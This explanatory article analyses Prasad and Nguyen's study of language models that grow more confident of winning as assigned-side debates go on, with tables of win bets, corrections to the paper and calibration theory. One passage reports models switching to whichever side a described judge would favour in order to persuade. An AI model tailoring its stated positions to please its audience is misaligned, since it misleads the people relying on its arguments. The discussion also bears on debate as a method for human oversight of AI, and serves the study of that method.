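# Confidence escalation in language models assigned sides in debates

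## What happens when two models argue opposite sides and each predicts who will win?

Researchers often have two large language models debate each other, to study how the models reason or to help a person decide which of two answers is right. Confidence escalation occurs when each model gives itself a higher chance of winning at the end of the debate than it did at the start, although only one can win. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) reported this pattern in models that were on the market in early 2025, several generations behind those of late 2026.

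One motion in the study was that US state governors should face recall elections when enough voters sign a petition. One model had instructions to argue for the motion and the other to argue against it. Each gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech it rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100, out of its opponent's sight. Across the debates in the study, the first ratings averaged about 73, with both sides usually well above 50, and the last averaged about 83.

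### Sides, estimates and calibration

A model's assigned side is the position that the experimenters tell it to argue, which may differ from the answer it would give to a neutral question. A win estimate is the number from 0 to 100 that a debater gives as its chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen collected these estimates by asking each model to bet from 0 to 100 on its own victory. A judge, who may be a person or another model, reads the debate and decides who won.

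Confidence escalation is a rise in a debater's win estimate from the first round to the last. Mutual overestimation means that both debaters in a debate put their chances of winning above 50 percent. Either can occur without the other. Two debaters who stay at 80 percent throughout show mutual overestimation but no escalation. A debater who climbs from 30 to 45 percent shows escalation, even though its estimate stays below 50. Such a climb is sensible if the debate is going well for that debater and the opponent's estimate falls by about as much. Oddly, the estimates in Prasad and Nguyen's debates tended to rise on both sides.

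Some of the debates were self-debates, in which two copies of the same model took opposite sides. The copies are equally skilled debaters, so neither has reason to expect to win on skill.

A win estimate is a form of stated confidence, meaning a probability that the model writes in its answer. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens and compute a probability for every candidate for the next token, so a researcher with access to the model's internals can also look up the probability of the answer "A" directly. Companies often do not give outsiders that access. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for using stated confidence, which anyone can collect from any model by asking. The paper also warns that the stated number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt or the model's tendency to follow instructions.

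*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, treats stated confidence as a kind of self-description, because a model that estimates its chance of answering a question correctly is describing its own expected behavior. A model's estimate of its chance of winning a debate depends on its own speeches, but also on speeches the opponent has yet to make and on how a judge will react to all of them.

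Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated model makes 100 forecasts at 70 percent, about 70 of them come true. If only 50 come true, the model is overconfident by 20 points, and if 85 do, it is underconfident by 15. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to whole sets of questions, subtracting the share of correct answers from average confidence.

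We can't judge calibration well from a single forecast, because an event with a 70 percent chance fails to happen three times in ten. The usual test therefore requires many forecasts and the outcome of each.

### Detecting overconfidence without knowing who won

It is hard to establish who won a debate on a policy motion, because there is no fact to look up and two judges who read the same speeches may disagree about who argued better. But if the debate is zero-sum, with exactly one winner, the two sides' probabilities of winning must add up to 100 percent.

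Suppose the debater in favor puts its chance of winning at 80 percent and the debater against puts its own at 75 percent. The second estimate implies that the side in favor has a 25 percent chance, so the two forecasts of the same event differ by 55 points. Whatever the true chance is, the two errors add up to at least 55 points, so we know without a judge's verdict that at least one debater is off by 27.5 points or more.

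Exactly half of the debaters in any set of these debates win, so the win estimates of well-calibrated debaters average 50. An average of 73 is therefore 23 points too high, regardless of who won each debate.

Prasad and Nguyen chose a zero-sum format so that they could test for overconfidence without knowing how hard each motion was. On a quiz, an average confidence of 73 percent might be justified because the questions might be easy, so an experimenter has to know how hard they are before calling the model overconfident. In a debate, a motion that is easy for one side is correspondingly hard for the other, so the difficulty cancels out when we add the two estimates.

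The idea of finding errors without an answer key is older than these debates. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed it for tasks where people cannot tell whether a model is right, perhaps because the model is better at the task than they are. They look for sets of answers that break a logical rule. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage. If it does not, at least one forecast is wrong, though the check cannot identify which. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, on positions where rotating or mirroring the board should not change who is winning. Its evaluations were consistent most of the time, but in a few cases the player's estimated chance of winning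 shifted by as much as 69 percent.

Checking whether the two predictions add up to 100% misses some errors. If one debater gives itself a 90% chance of winning and the other gives itself 10%, the total is 100%, but both predictions are wrong if the true chances are 50% each. The check also can't show how much of the error comes from each debater. If they predict 80% and 75%, the first may be exactly right and the second 55 points too high.

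Debates also differ from the tests that Fluri and colleagues ran, which compared answers from one model that ought to agree with itself. Two debaters are separate forecasters, and they can reasonably disagree if they have different information, as two people might about a football match. The difference is smaller in self-debate, because both predictions come from the same model and mostly the instructions vary. Some difference may remain, depending on what each copy has read before it makes its prediction.

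### Winning, being right and answering freely

Expecting one's side to win is different from believing that it is true, though the two are easily confused. A defense lawyer may be convinced that the client committed the crime and still expect an acquittal because the evidence is weak. An advocate may also be sure of the facts but expect the jury to get them wrong.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, observed something similar in language models. They began by measuring what four models "believed" about 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They put each question to each model five times and took the most frequent answer as the model's prior belief, then reworded the questions and threw out every one on which any model failed to hold its position. That left 145. In the next step they described a judge whose character clashed with the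 model's belief, for example a vindictive person for a model that had put duty above retribution, and let the model pick the side it wanted to defend. The models frequently went over to the side that the judge would presumably like. Without a description of the judge they rarely changed sides. What they chose to argue thus depended heavily on whom they had to persuade, and their earlier answers did not settle it. (Carro and colleagues call their method of measuring beliefs relatively weak, and a stable answer to a reworded question is indeed a modest test of belief.)

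In the same experiments, however, the models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they had stated earlier, so a debater whose assigned side matches its prior belief may have reason to give itself a somewhat higher chance of winning. When a model debates a copy of itself, at most one copy can have this advantage, because both start with the same beliefs and argue opposite sides.

The side itself also matters. When both debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge, a smaller model, favored the same answer to a given question in an average of 84.5 percent of its decisions across different pairs of debaters. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's own opinions strongly influenced these decisions. If results depend that much on the side, being assigned one doesn't justify optimism, and a debater with the side the judge usually rejects should put its chance of winning well below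 50 percent.

Confidence in an assigned answer is a different quantity from confidence in an answer the model chose freely. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate as a way for weaker judges to supervise stronger AI, and distinguished "assigned-role" from "open-role" formats. In their assigned-role debates, neither debater chooses which answer to defend. In open debate, one debater defends the answer the same model would pick if asked the question directly. Its opponent has to defend the other answer, so one of the two still argues an assigned side.

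In other settings, the models have no assigned sides. Multi-agent debate usually means that several models exchange answers and reasons to reach a joint answer, and any of them may change its answer. *CRAwDAD* (2025) studied two models discussing questions about cause and effect in this way. They were much more confident in the answers they finally agreed on than they had been at the outset. Both models can reasonably report 95 percent confidence in this setting, because two models that settle on the same answer can both be right. In 577 cases, the discussion corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had given with more than 90 percent confidence.

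In *CRAwDAD*, a model that stuck to its original answer did not lower its confidence after hearing criticism, which looks more like the debates with assigned sides. But the model was rating whether its answer was correct, and it was free to abandon that answer, so this is at best indirect evidence about how models estimate their chances of winning.

### What calibration research had covered before

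Earlier research on calibration dealt mostly with single questions that have known answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues trace it to work from 2022 by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues and by Stephanie Lin and colleagues, which showed that language models can express calibrated confidence when prompted suitably. In 2023 Miao Xiong and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was often too high, although calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

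Later studies of the same type have had mixed results. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, which were on average 88 percent confident in their answers and correct 79 percent of the time. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When they guessed a person's age at death to within one year, given only the person's sex and an age the person had already reached, their average confidence was 34.2 percent, but the true chance of being right was 9.6 percent.

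ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who guesses at random among four options and honestly says 25 percent every time scores 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with 0.105, while five of the 15 did worse than the honest guesser. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two best, was underconfident in all four categories of question. Overconfidence is thus common in language models but by no means universal, and a model that does well on a quiz might still give inflated numbers in a debate.

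More recently, researchers have tested models on questions without known answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select open math problems in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of solving each. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its estimates averaged 61.7 percent, but it solved nine, or 10.3 percent. The estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking problems. When a solved problem was compared with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher estimate about 71 percent of the time. However, the model had picked only problems it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of solving, which probably favored problems whose chances it had overestimated.

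None of these calibration studies includes an opponent. The model receives a question and gives a number for its confidence, so we can't tell from the results whether that confidence moves in the right direction once an opponent starts to reply.

Debates with assigned sides raise several questions. How much does confidence rise, and how much of the rise depends on the way Prasad and Nguyen asked for the numbers? When is it irrational for both sides to expect to win, given that they may know different things? The numbers may not express expectations, because a model told to argue for a side may keep arguing when asked for its odds of winning. If the inflation is real, what causes it, what lowers it, and are human advocates any better? The answers matter for proposals to supervise AI through debate, and perhaps for groups of models that deliberate and for single models that assess their own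 work. For now, the direct evidence on assigned sides comes from one study, and newer models may behave differently.

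## How was the escalation measured, and how large was it?

Prasad and Nguyen published their results in May 2025 and had revised them twice by 9 June. They used ten models from five companies: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic; o3-mini and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI; Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B from Google; Qwen-Max and QwQ-32B from Alibaba; and DeepSeek Chat and a small version of R1 from DeepSeek. Several of these were cheap even at the time.

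### The debates

The six motions were adapted from the World Schools Debating Championships, a competition for secondary-school teams. Besides recall elections for governors, they covered a single carbon market for the G20 countries, a 15 percent cap on any one shareholder's voting rights in large social media platforms, equal airtime for political parties on television news, the role of governments in space, and whether professors should campaign on issues within their field. Four of the six name a rival policy, so the opposition has a definite position to argue for. In the recall debate, for example, it has to defend a system in which only the state legislature can remove a governor mid-term.

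In each of the three rounds, both sides wrote their speeches at the same time, so neither saw the other's speech for that round before finishing its own. A model writing its opening knew only the motion and its assigned side. It could read both openings before writing its rebuttal, and all four earlier speeches before writing its closing.

After each speech, the model placed a bet and gave its reasons, which the opponent could not see in most of the debates. The reasons did not always match the bet. The opening bet is a useful baseline because the model had not yet read anything from its opponent. Each later bet came right after the model's own speech, before it had read the opponent's speech from that round, so the closing bet did not take the opponent's closing speech into account.

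The instructions for the speeches were long and strict. In its rebuttal, a model had to pick three points of disagreement, quote the opponent on each, and explain why winning that point was crucial. It then had to list weaknesses in its own responses and finish with sections headed "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win". In its closing speech, it had to identify gaps in the opponent's replies and explain why any points it had lost did not undermine its case.

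A model had therefore just written the case for its own victory when it stated its chance of winning. This might well raise the number, although the list of weaknesses could lower it. Prasad and Nguyen created their self-debate conditions by adding a few sentences to the end of the same prompt, so we can't determine how much the speech instructions contributed by comparing the conditions.

The debaters also received the criteria for judging. Specific statistics and verifiable cases counted for more than expert testimony, which counted for more than general examples. Unanswered arguments counted as conceded, and speaking style did not count.

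### Debates between different models

In the first 60 debates, each model faced a different model. The average bet rose from 72.9 after the openings to 77.7 after the rebuttals and 83.3 after the closings.

Average confidence ended 33 points above the correct value of 50, and 23 of those points were present before either side had seen the other's arguments. The debate added the other ten in two steps of about five points each. The initial overconfidence and the later rise may be separate problems with different causes. A model could start too optimistic and then update sensibly, or start at 50 and drift upward.

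Prasad and Nguyen calculated a probability below one in 10,000 that the opening average would be so far above 50 by chance. Their test treats the 120 opening bets as independent, but the same ten models made all of them on only six motions, so the correct probability is larger than they calculated. This hardly matters here, because every model's opening average was above 65.

Mutual overestimation was common in the closing bets. Both debaters bet above 50 in all 60 debates, and both bet above 75 in 37 of them (61.7 percent).

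The size of the escalation varied widely between models. Gemma 3 27B's average confidence rose about 21 points, from 67.5 to 88.3. Average confidence for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from the same company, fell slightly, from 65.4 to about 64, though its bets were still about 14 points too high. Each average comes from only 11 to 13 debates, so small differences between models mean little, but a gap of more than 20 points is harder to dismiss.

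Three of the ten (o3-mini, QwQ-32B and the small R1 model) are reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. They made the three highest opening bets, averaging between 77.5 and 79.1, so the extra reasoning did not make them less confident of winning. GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model, came close with 75.

### Debates between copies of one model

To rule out differences in skill, Prasad and Nguyen ran three more sets of 60 debates, in which each model debated a copy of itself six times per set.

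In the ordinary self-debates, the researchers told each debater that its opponent was "without question another copy of yourself" and equally competent. In another set, they added that the model had, by definition, exactly a 50 percent chance of winning. In the last set, each copy could see what the other had bet.

| Condition | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
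| Self-debate | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Self-debate, told "exactly 50%" | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Self-debate, public bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

Average confidence rose in all four conditions. It rose by about 11 points in the ordinary self-debates, slightly more than in the debates between different models, so differences in skill can't be the main reason for the escalation.

The opening bets fell from 72.9 to 64.1 when the opponent was a copy. The debaters had not yet seen an opposing speech in either condition, so the drop must come almost entirely from the added sentences. The models did take some account of being told that they faced an equal, but on average too little.

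That average conceals very different reactions, as the bets of the individual models show:

| Model | Different models, opening | Self-debate, opening | Told "exactly 50%", opening | Told "exactly 50%", closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.7 | 71.3 | 54.6 | 61.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 74.6 | 54.6 | 49.2 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (small version) | 79.1 | 76.7 | 55.8 | 57.6 |
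| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.4 | 43.3 | 36.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.5 | 68.8 | 53.3 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.0 | 67.1 | 57.1 | 65.8 |
| o3-mini | 77.5 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen-Max | 73.3 | 62.1 | 43.3 | 61.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.8 | 70.8 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

DeepSeek Chat lowered its opening bet by 20 points when told it was facing a copy of itself, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B hardly changed theirs. Gemini 2.0 Flash lowered its bet by 22 points to 43, below the even odds of 50 that are correct against an identical opponent. Its underconfidence partly offsets the other models' overconfidence, so the average bet in self-debates is closer to 50 than most of the individual models' bets were.

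When the prompt gave the answer, the opening bets averaged exactly 50.0, but only some of the models complied by betting about 50. Others bet more, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max bet much less, and the errors happened to cancel out.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which each went up by about 18 points, account for half of the later rise in average confidence to 57.1. Most of Gemini's increase, from 36 to 54, brought it back toward the number in its instructions. Qwen-Max rose past that number, from 43 to 62. The other eight models rose by a little over four points on average, from about 53 to 57.

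In two of those eight models, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, average confidence did not rise from opening to closing. Both stayed at about 50, although they had opened near 78 in debates against other models. So the escalation is not inevitable, even in models that are very overconfident without the extra sentence. The averages don't show whether these two models used the reasoning about equal opponents or just repeated the number in the prompt.

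The seven-point rise is therefore weaker evidence than the rises of ten or eleven points in the other conditions. Still, several models became more confident after reading the correct answer in their instructions. GPT-4o mini's confidence, for example, rose from 57 at the start to 66 at the end.

When the bets were public, the average bet in every round stayed within about a point of the average in the ordinary self-debates. It still rose by nearly 11 points in later rounds, even though a debater who bet 70 could see that its copy had also bet 70 and that the two bets could not both be right.

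### Why the jury's verdicts don't help

The zero-sum test can't show whether the debaters who bet more were more likely to win, because that requires a verdict on each debate. A model whose bets run 20 points too high could still be good at telling a winning debate from a losing one.

Prasad and Nguyen tried to determine who won each of the 60 debates between different models. Human experts would have cost too much, so they used six AI judges: two copies each of QwQ-32B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek Chat. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek Chat were also debaters. Each judge read the speeches without seeing the debaters' bets, named a winner and scored how clear the win was from 0 to 100. The side with the higher total score won the debate.

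The judges were unanimous in 23 of the 60 debates (38.3 percent). One judge dissented in 11 debates and two in 19. In the remaining seven, the jury split three against three, so the scores alone decided the winner. The judges disagreed in half of the debates about space policy and in 80 percent of those about shareholding in social media companies.

They also favored one side, with the Opposition winning 71.7 percent of the debates. Prasad and Nguyen had written the motions to be balanced and could not explain the result. The motions may have been harder to defend than they looked, or the format or the judges may have disadvantaged the side proposing a change. The judge that Carro and colleagues used preferred particular answers even more strongly.

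Each debater's calibration depends on whether the jury's tilt toward the Opposition reflects a real advantage. Suppose two debaters both bet 72. If the Opposition really does win 72 percent of the time, the Opposition debater's bet is about right and the other debater's is 44 points too high. If the tilt is just a fault of the jury, both bets may be 22 points too high. The average error is 22 points either way.

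Prasad and Nguyen tested candidate judges on six sample debates before the main debates. Some candidates agreed with human experts more than others, and some consistently favored one side, which was a reason to use a panel. But no human expert checked the jury's verdicts on the main debates, so Prasad and Nguyen sensibly based their conclusions on the sums of the bets instead. This leaves open whether the models' bets contained any useful information about who would win.

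The tilt may also matter for the self-debates, because equally skilled copies don't have equal chances if one side of the motion is easier to win. Each model was told it had exactly a 50 percent chance of winning, which is true only if the sides are balanced or the model ignores which side it is on.

### A longer debate

Prasad and Nguyen also ran 28 four-round debates using five of the models. The average bet rose about nine points, from 49.7 to 58.6, which was about as large as the rise in most of the three-round debates.

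The starting point is odd, though, because the average opening bet was above 63 in all the three-round conditions except the one that mentioned 50 percent. The five models' results elsewhere don't support the explanation that they happened to be unusually cautious. Any five of the ten models had an average opening bet of at least 69 against different models. In the ordinary self-debates, even the five lowest averaged almost 57, including Gemini 2.0 Flash's unusually low 43.

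The choice of models therefore probably explains only part of the low start. An average of 49.7 would make sense if the prompt had told the models that their chance of winning was 50 percent, but other differences in the setup could have had a similar effect. Until someone identifies the reason, the longer debates are better evidence that bets rise than of how high they start.

### Errors in the paper

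The paper contains several mistakes that could mislead a reader who takes a single number from it. In two of them, it reports a result from the debates between different models as the result for the whole study.

One table gives the overall average opening bet as 72.92, while another gives 62.62. The lower figure is right because it is the average of the four conditions, while the higher one covers only debates between different models. The text also gives 61.7 percent as the share of all debates in which both sides bet above 50, but the paper's table gives 87.5 percent, or 210 of 240. The 61.7 percent figure is the share of debates between different models in which both sides bet above 75.

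The corrected share makes mutual overestimation look more common overall, but not universal. All 30 exceptions came from the self-debates, where both copies bet above 50 in 150 of 180 debates.

A more serious discrepancy concerns the public bets. According to the text, the models in this condition did not receive the sentence about a 50 percent chance, but the prompt printed in the appendix includes it. If the models did read that sentence, the condition would test something different, and its results would be far more striking, because the models would have opened at 63.5 immediately after reading that their chance was exactly 50.

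The results suggest that the appendix is wrong. The models in the other condition, which were given the sentence, opened at 50.0 on average. The models making public bets opened at 63.5, almost the same as the 64.1 in ordinary self-debates without the sentence. It would be a strange coincidence if publicity had raised the bets by just enough to cancel the effect of the sentence. Prasad and Nguyen released their code, which should include the prompt.

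None of these mistakes affects the averages for the separate conditions, which agree with the results for the individual models. The rises from 72.9 to 83.3 and from 64.1 to 75.2 do not depend on the jury, the longer debates or the disputed prompt.

### Newer models

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication on newer models. The closest later experiments measured something else. *CRAwDAD* recorded models' confidence in answers they were free to change. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) counted how often three copies of a model talked each other into or out of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

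We therefore don't know whether current models do the same. Guessing from the ten tested models is risky because, under the same instructions, confidence rose by 15 points or more in some and stayed flat in Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A follow-up study of the escalation would cost little. Prasad and Nguyen report spending about $13 in total on some eight million tokens, with half of the money going to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They label this as the cost of the debates between different models, but their table lists about 60 debates for each model, and each model took part in only about 12 debates of that kind. The total therefore probably covers several of the other conditions too. Human judges would be the expensive part of a better study, but they aren't needed to measure the escalation.

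## Is it irrational for both sides to expect to win?

Two forecasters who know different things can reasonably give different probabilities for the same event, so both sides may have good grounds for optimism in a single debate, even though only one can win. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go too far when they call it "a logical impossibility" for both to bet more than 75 on themselves. Over many debates, however, the optimism of well-calibrated debaters has to be offset by equal pessimism, and most of the models were rarely pessimistic.

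This argument takes the bets at face value, as probabilities of winning, which is itself open to doubt.

### How both sides can be right to be confident

Suppose each side wins half the debates in a series. Before betting, each debater receives a private hint about who will win, and each hint is right 80 percent of the time. Whichever side wins, whether one hint is right doesn't affect the chance that the other is. A debater should bet 80 if its hint favors its own side and 20 if it favors the opponent.

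| Bets | Which hints are right | Share of debates |
|---|---|---|
| Winner 80, loser 20 | Both | 64% |
| Both 80 | Only the winner's | 16% |
| Both 20 | Only the loser's | 16% |
| Winner 20, loser 80 | Neither | 4% |

In 16 percent of the debates both sides bet 80, and neither has made a mistake. In 100 debates the debaters place 100 bets of 80 (64 in the first row, 32 in the second and four in the last), and 80 of those bets win, so the bets are perfectly calibrated. The hints also lead both sides to bet 20 in another 16 percent of the debates, so the average bet is 50.

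The models had some private information too. Prasad and Nguyen argue that both debaters see the same transcript, but each debater bet after writing a speech that its opponent had not yet read. A debater that thought its own speech unusually good might reasonably have bet more than 50 before finding out that its opponent's was just as good.

Private information should have mattered less as the debate went on, because the two debaters had more speeches in common. If it explained the high bets, the two forecasts would probably have moved closer together. Instead, in debates between different models, the two bets, which should have added up to 100, totaled about 146 on average after the openings and 167 after the closings.

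### Why it can't happen on average

Half of all debaters win, whatever private information they have, so well-calibrated bets must average 50. This holds however accurate the information is, whether or not the two debaters' hints tend to err together, and even if one side of the motion is easier to defend. If the Opposition really wins 72 percent of the time, which is roughly how often the AI jury favored it, well-calibrated Opposition debaters bet 72 on average and their opponents bet 28.

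In the debates between different models, every closing bet was above 50, so no low bets offset the high ones. None of the ordinary self-debates ended with both copies at 50 or below, either.

Sixty debates are enough to rule out bad luck. The sum of two bets must lie between 0 and 200, so if its true average is 100, its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies from debate to debate, can't exceed 100 points. The average over 60 independent debates would then typically differ from 100 by no more than about 13 points, but it actually differed by 67. The debates weren't fully independent, because the same models and motions recurred, but the dependence would have to be very strong for chance to produce a difference that large.

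### How often both sides can bet above 75

Prasad and Nguyen emphasize that both debaters closed with bets above 75 in 61.7 percent of the debates between different models. Whether this proves miscalibration depends on how often well-calibrated debaters could do the same.

The rule about averages sets a loose limit on how often both debaters can bet above 75. Two such bets add up to more than 150, and the sum has to average 100, so this can happen in at most two thirds of debates, even if both debaters bet zero in all the others. A rate of 61.7 percent is within that limit.

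Besides a correct average, calibration requires at least three quarters of the bets above 75 to win, so each losing bet above 75 must be offset by at least three winning ones. When both debaters bet above 75, one bet loses and the other wins. The two additional winning bets must come from two other debates in which only the winner bet above 75. So at most one debate in three can have both bets above 75.

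Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions*, proved a more general inequality that leads to the same limit for two experts who start from the same probability and then receive different information. They also showed that the experts' probabilities for an event can differ by at most 50 points on average, which happens when one expert knows nothing and says 50 percent while the other already knows the outcome. In the closing round of the debates between different models, the two sides' implied probabilities for the same result differed by 67 points on average.

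The 61.7 percent figure is therefore strong evidence of miscalibration even without the averages, since it is nearly twice the limit. The self-debate figures are weaker evidence. Both copies' closing bets were above 75 in 35.0 percent of the ordinary self-debates and 33.3 percent of those with public bets, which is about the most that calibration allows. The average bets show the miscalibration in these debates, since they were about 75 and 74 when they should have been 50.

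Even a share of one third is suspicious in the self-debates. Well-calibrated debaters could reach it only if, in nearly all the remaining debates, the winner bet about 75 and the loser bet close to zero. But in the ordinary self-debates, whenever one debater's final bet was above 75, the opponent's was above 50.

### When confidence may rise

So far we have considered only the level of the bets. To decide whether the increase during the debate was also irrational, we need a rule for how probabilities should change.

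The martingale property is the rule that a rational agent's expected future probability equals its current one. Suppose a debater puts its chance of winning at 70 percent and is sure that it will say 80 percent after the next round. It already has reason to say 80 percent and should say so now. New evidence can move the estimate a long way, but a rational debater can't expect it to rise or fall on average.

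The estimate may still rise more often than it falls. A debater whose estimate is 70 percent might have a 90 percent chance of rising to 75 and a 10 percent chance of dropping to 25. Its expected estimate is still 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 25 = 70 percent. A rise in one debate, or even in most debates, is therefore not a sign of irrationality.

A rise in the average is different, because the average already includes any collapses. In the debates between different models, the average bet rose by about ten points, so someone who knew nothing about a particular debate could have predicted that the debaters would become more confident. Well-calibrated debaters would not have shown such a predictable rise, because the two bets are on opposite outcomes and an average gain for one side would have come with an equal average loss for the other.

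How a debater's confidence should change after an opponent's speech depends on how good the speech is compared with what the debater expected. A weak speech from an opponent who seemed formidable should raise it. If the debater could predict that the speech would make it less confident, it should have lowered its estimate before reading the speech. Prasad and Nguyen instead write that encountering opposing viewpoints "should moderate extreme confidence", so they call the models' rise in confidence anti-Bayesian.

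In the example with the hints, suppose a debater who has bet 80 learns what its opponent bet. If the opponent bet 20, both hints favor the debater, and it should raise its estimate to 94 percent, because it wins 64 out of every 68 debates like this. If the opponent also bet 80, the hints cancel out and the estimate should fall to 50 percent. Before learning the bet, the debater should expect a 20 about 68 percent of the time and an 80 the other 32 percent, so its new estimate will average 80 percent, the same as its original estimate.

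The models started out overconfident, so a drop toward 50 would have been an improvement. But that drop would have been predictable, so it would have broken the martingale property too. An agent whose first estimate is wrong can correct it only by changing predictably.

### Bayes' rule with wrong assumptions

Miscalibrated debaters don't necessarily break Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. An agent using the rule revises its probability of winning based on how likely the evidence would be if it were winning and if it were losing. It can apply the rule correctly and still be miscalibrated if it is wrong about those likelihoods.

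Suppose a debater estimates that it has a 73 percent chance of winning after its opening speech. It also estimates that it writes a convincing rebuttal in 90 percent of the debates it wins and 50 percent of those it loses. If it finds its rebuttal convincing, Bayes' rule raises its estimated chance of winning to 83 percent. But it expects to write an unconvincing rebuttal in about one debate in five, which would lower the estimate to 35 percent, so before writing the rebuttal it doesn't expect its estimate to rise on average.

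But if the model finds every rebuttal it writes convincing, its estimate rises to 83 every time. Its arithmetic is correct in each debate, but its assumption about its own judgment is wrong. A person who debated often might notice that they never found their own rebuttals unconvincing. The models had no record of earlier debates that would show this.

Molavi (2021) showed in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* that if there are finitely many possible outcomes and an agent initially gives each some chance, any pattern of later beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule under some assumption about the evidence to come. The later beliefs have to average out to the first one only if the agent is also right about how often it will see each kind of evidence.

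A bet strictly between 0 and 100 gives both outcomes of a debate some probability, so the average rise doesn't prove that the models broke Bayes' rule, although it does prove that the bets were miscalibrated. The remedy depends on the cause. A model that mishandles evidence needs to learn to update better, while one that always rates its own speeches highly needs a more realistic estimate of how often a losing side rates itself as winning.

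### What changes when the bets are public

Private information can justify two high bets only while it stays private. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved this for two people who start with the same probabilities, known as a common prior, and then learn different things. If their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A fact is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

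If both debaters bet 80, one thinks the side in favor has an 80 percent chance of winning and the other thinks it has a 20 percent chance. When the bets are common knowledge, Aumann's theorem rules out this combination, so the debaters could not both overestimate their chances, even in a single debate.

This happens because an opponent's confidence is itself evidence. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) makes the same point when discussing the theorem, treating another person's differing opinion as valuable information that one should take into account. In the example with the hints, two debaters who see each other bet 80 should both move to 50 straight away. Reaching agreement can take longer in other cases. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two people who keep announcing their probabilities to each other will keep revising them until they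 agree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* recounts.

The self-debates with public bets came fairly close to meeting these conditions, because the two copies started with much the same beliefs, apart from what their instructions added. If both copies opened with a bet of 65, for example, they had good reason to lower their bets. But the average bet rose about as much as it did when the bets were private.

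The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the closing bets, because a debater placing its closing bet had presumably seen only the opponent's earlier bets, and it had just written a speech that the opponent had not read. Perfect common knowledge is also hard to achieve, but *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that large disagreements remain impossible when the knowledge is only approximately common. Its result also holds when each person knows only the range in which the other's probability lies, which matters because a bet of 70 may be rounded.

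According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can also keep disagreeing if they lack common knowledge that both update by Bayes' rule. A debater might then dismiss its opponent's high bet as a mistake. This is hard to justify in a self-debate, where the prompt says the opponent is an identical copy. If the debater ignores the copy's bet of 70 because the copy is overconfident, it should doubt its own bet of 70 for the same reason. It would have a better reason to ignore the public bet if it thought the bet was a bluff, since a bluff reveals little about what the opponent expects.

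### The Martingale Score

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the martingale property to test language models for belief entrenchment, a tendency to move further toward whatever one already believes. The test does not measure confidence escalation, although its results might seem to confirm it or, in one case, to contradict it.

For each question, they take the belief at one point in the reasoning, *b*, and the change in belief that follows, Δ*b*. They then fit a straight line through the results for many questions:

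Δ*b* = β₀ + β₁*b*

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁. If the martingale property holds, *b* doesn't help predict the change, so the slope is zero. A positive slope means that the change tends to be more upward, or less downward, when the initial belief is higher. A model that moves from 80 to 85 percent on half the questions and from 20 to 15 percent on the other half has a score of about 0.17, although its average belief doesn't change.

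If every debater's bet rises by ten points, the slope is zero because the change doesn't depend on the initial bet. The rise appears only in the intercept, β₀, which equals ten points. In their appendix, He and colleagues derive that the martingale property also requires a zero intercept, but their score doesn't include the intercept. A score of zero therefore doesn't rule out confidence escalation, nor does a positive score establish it.

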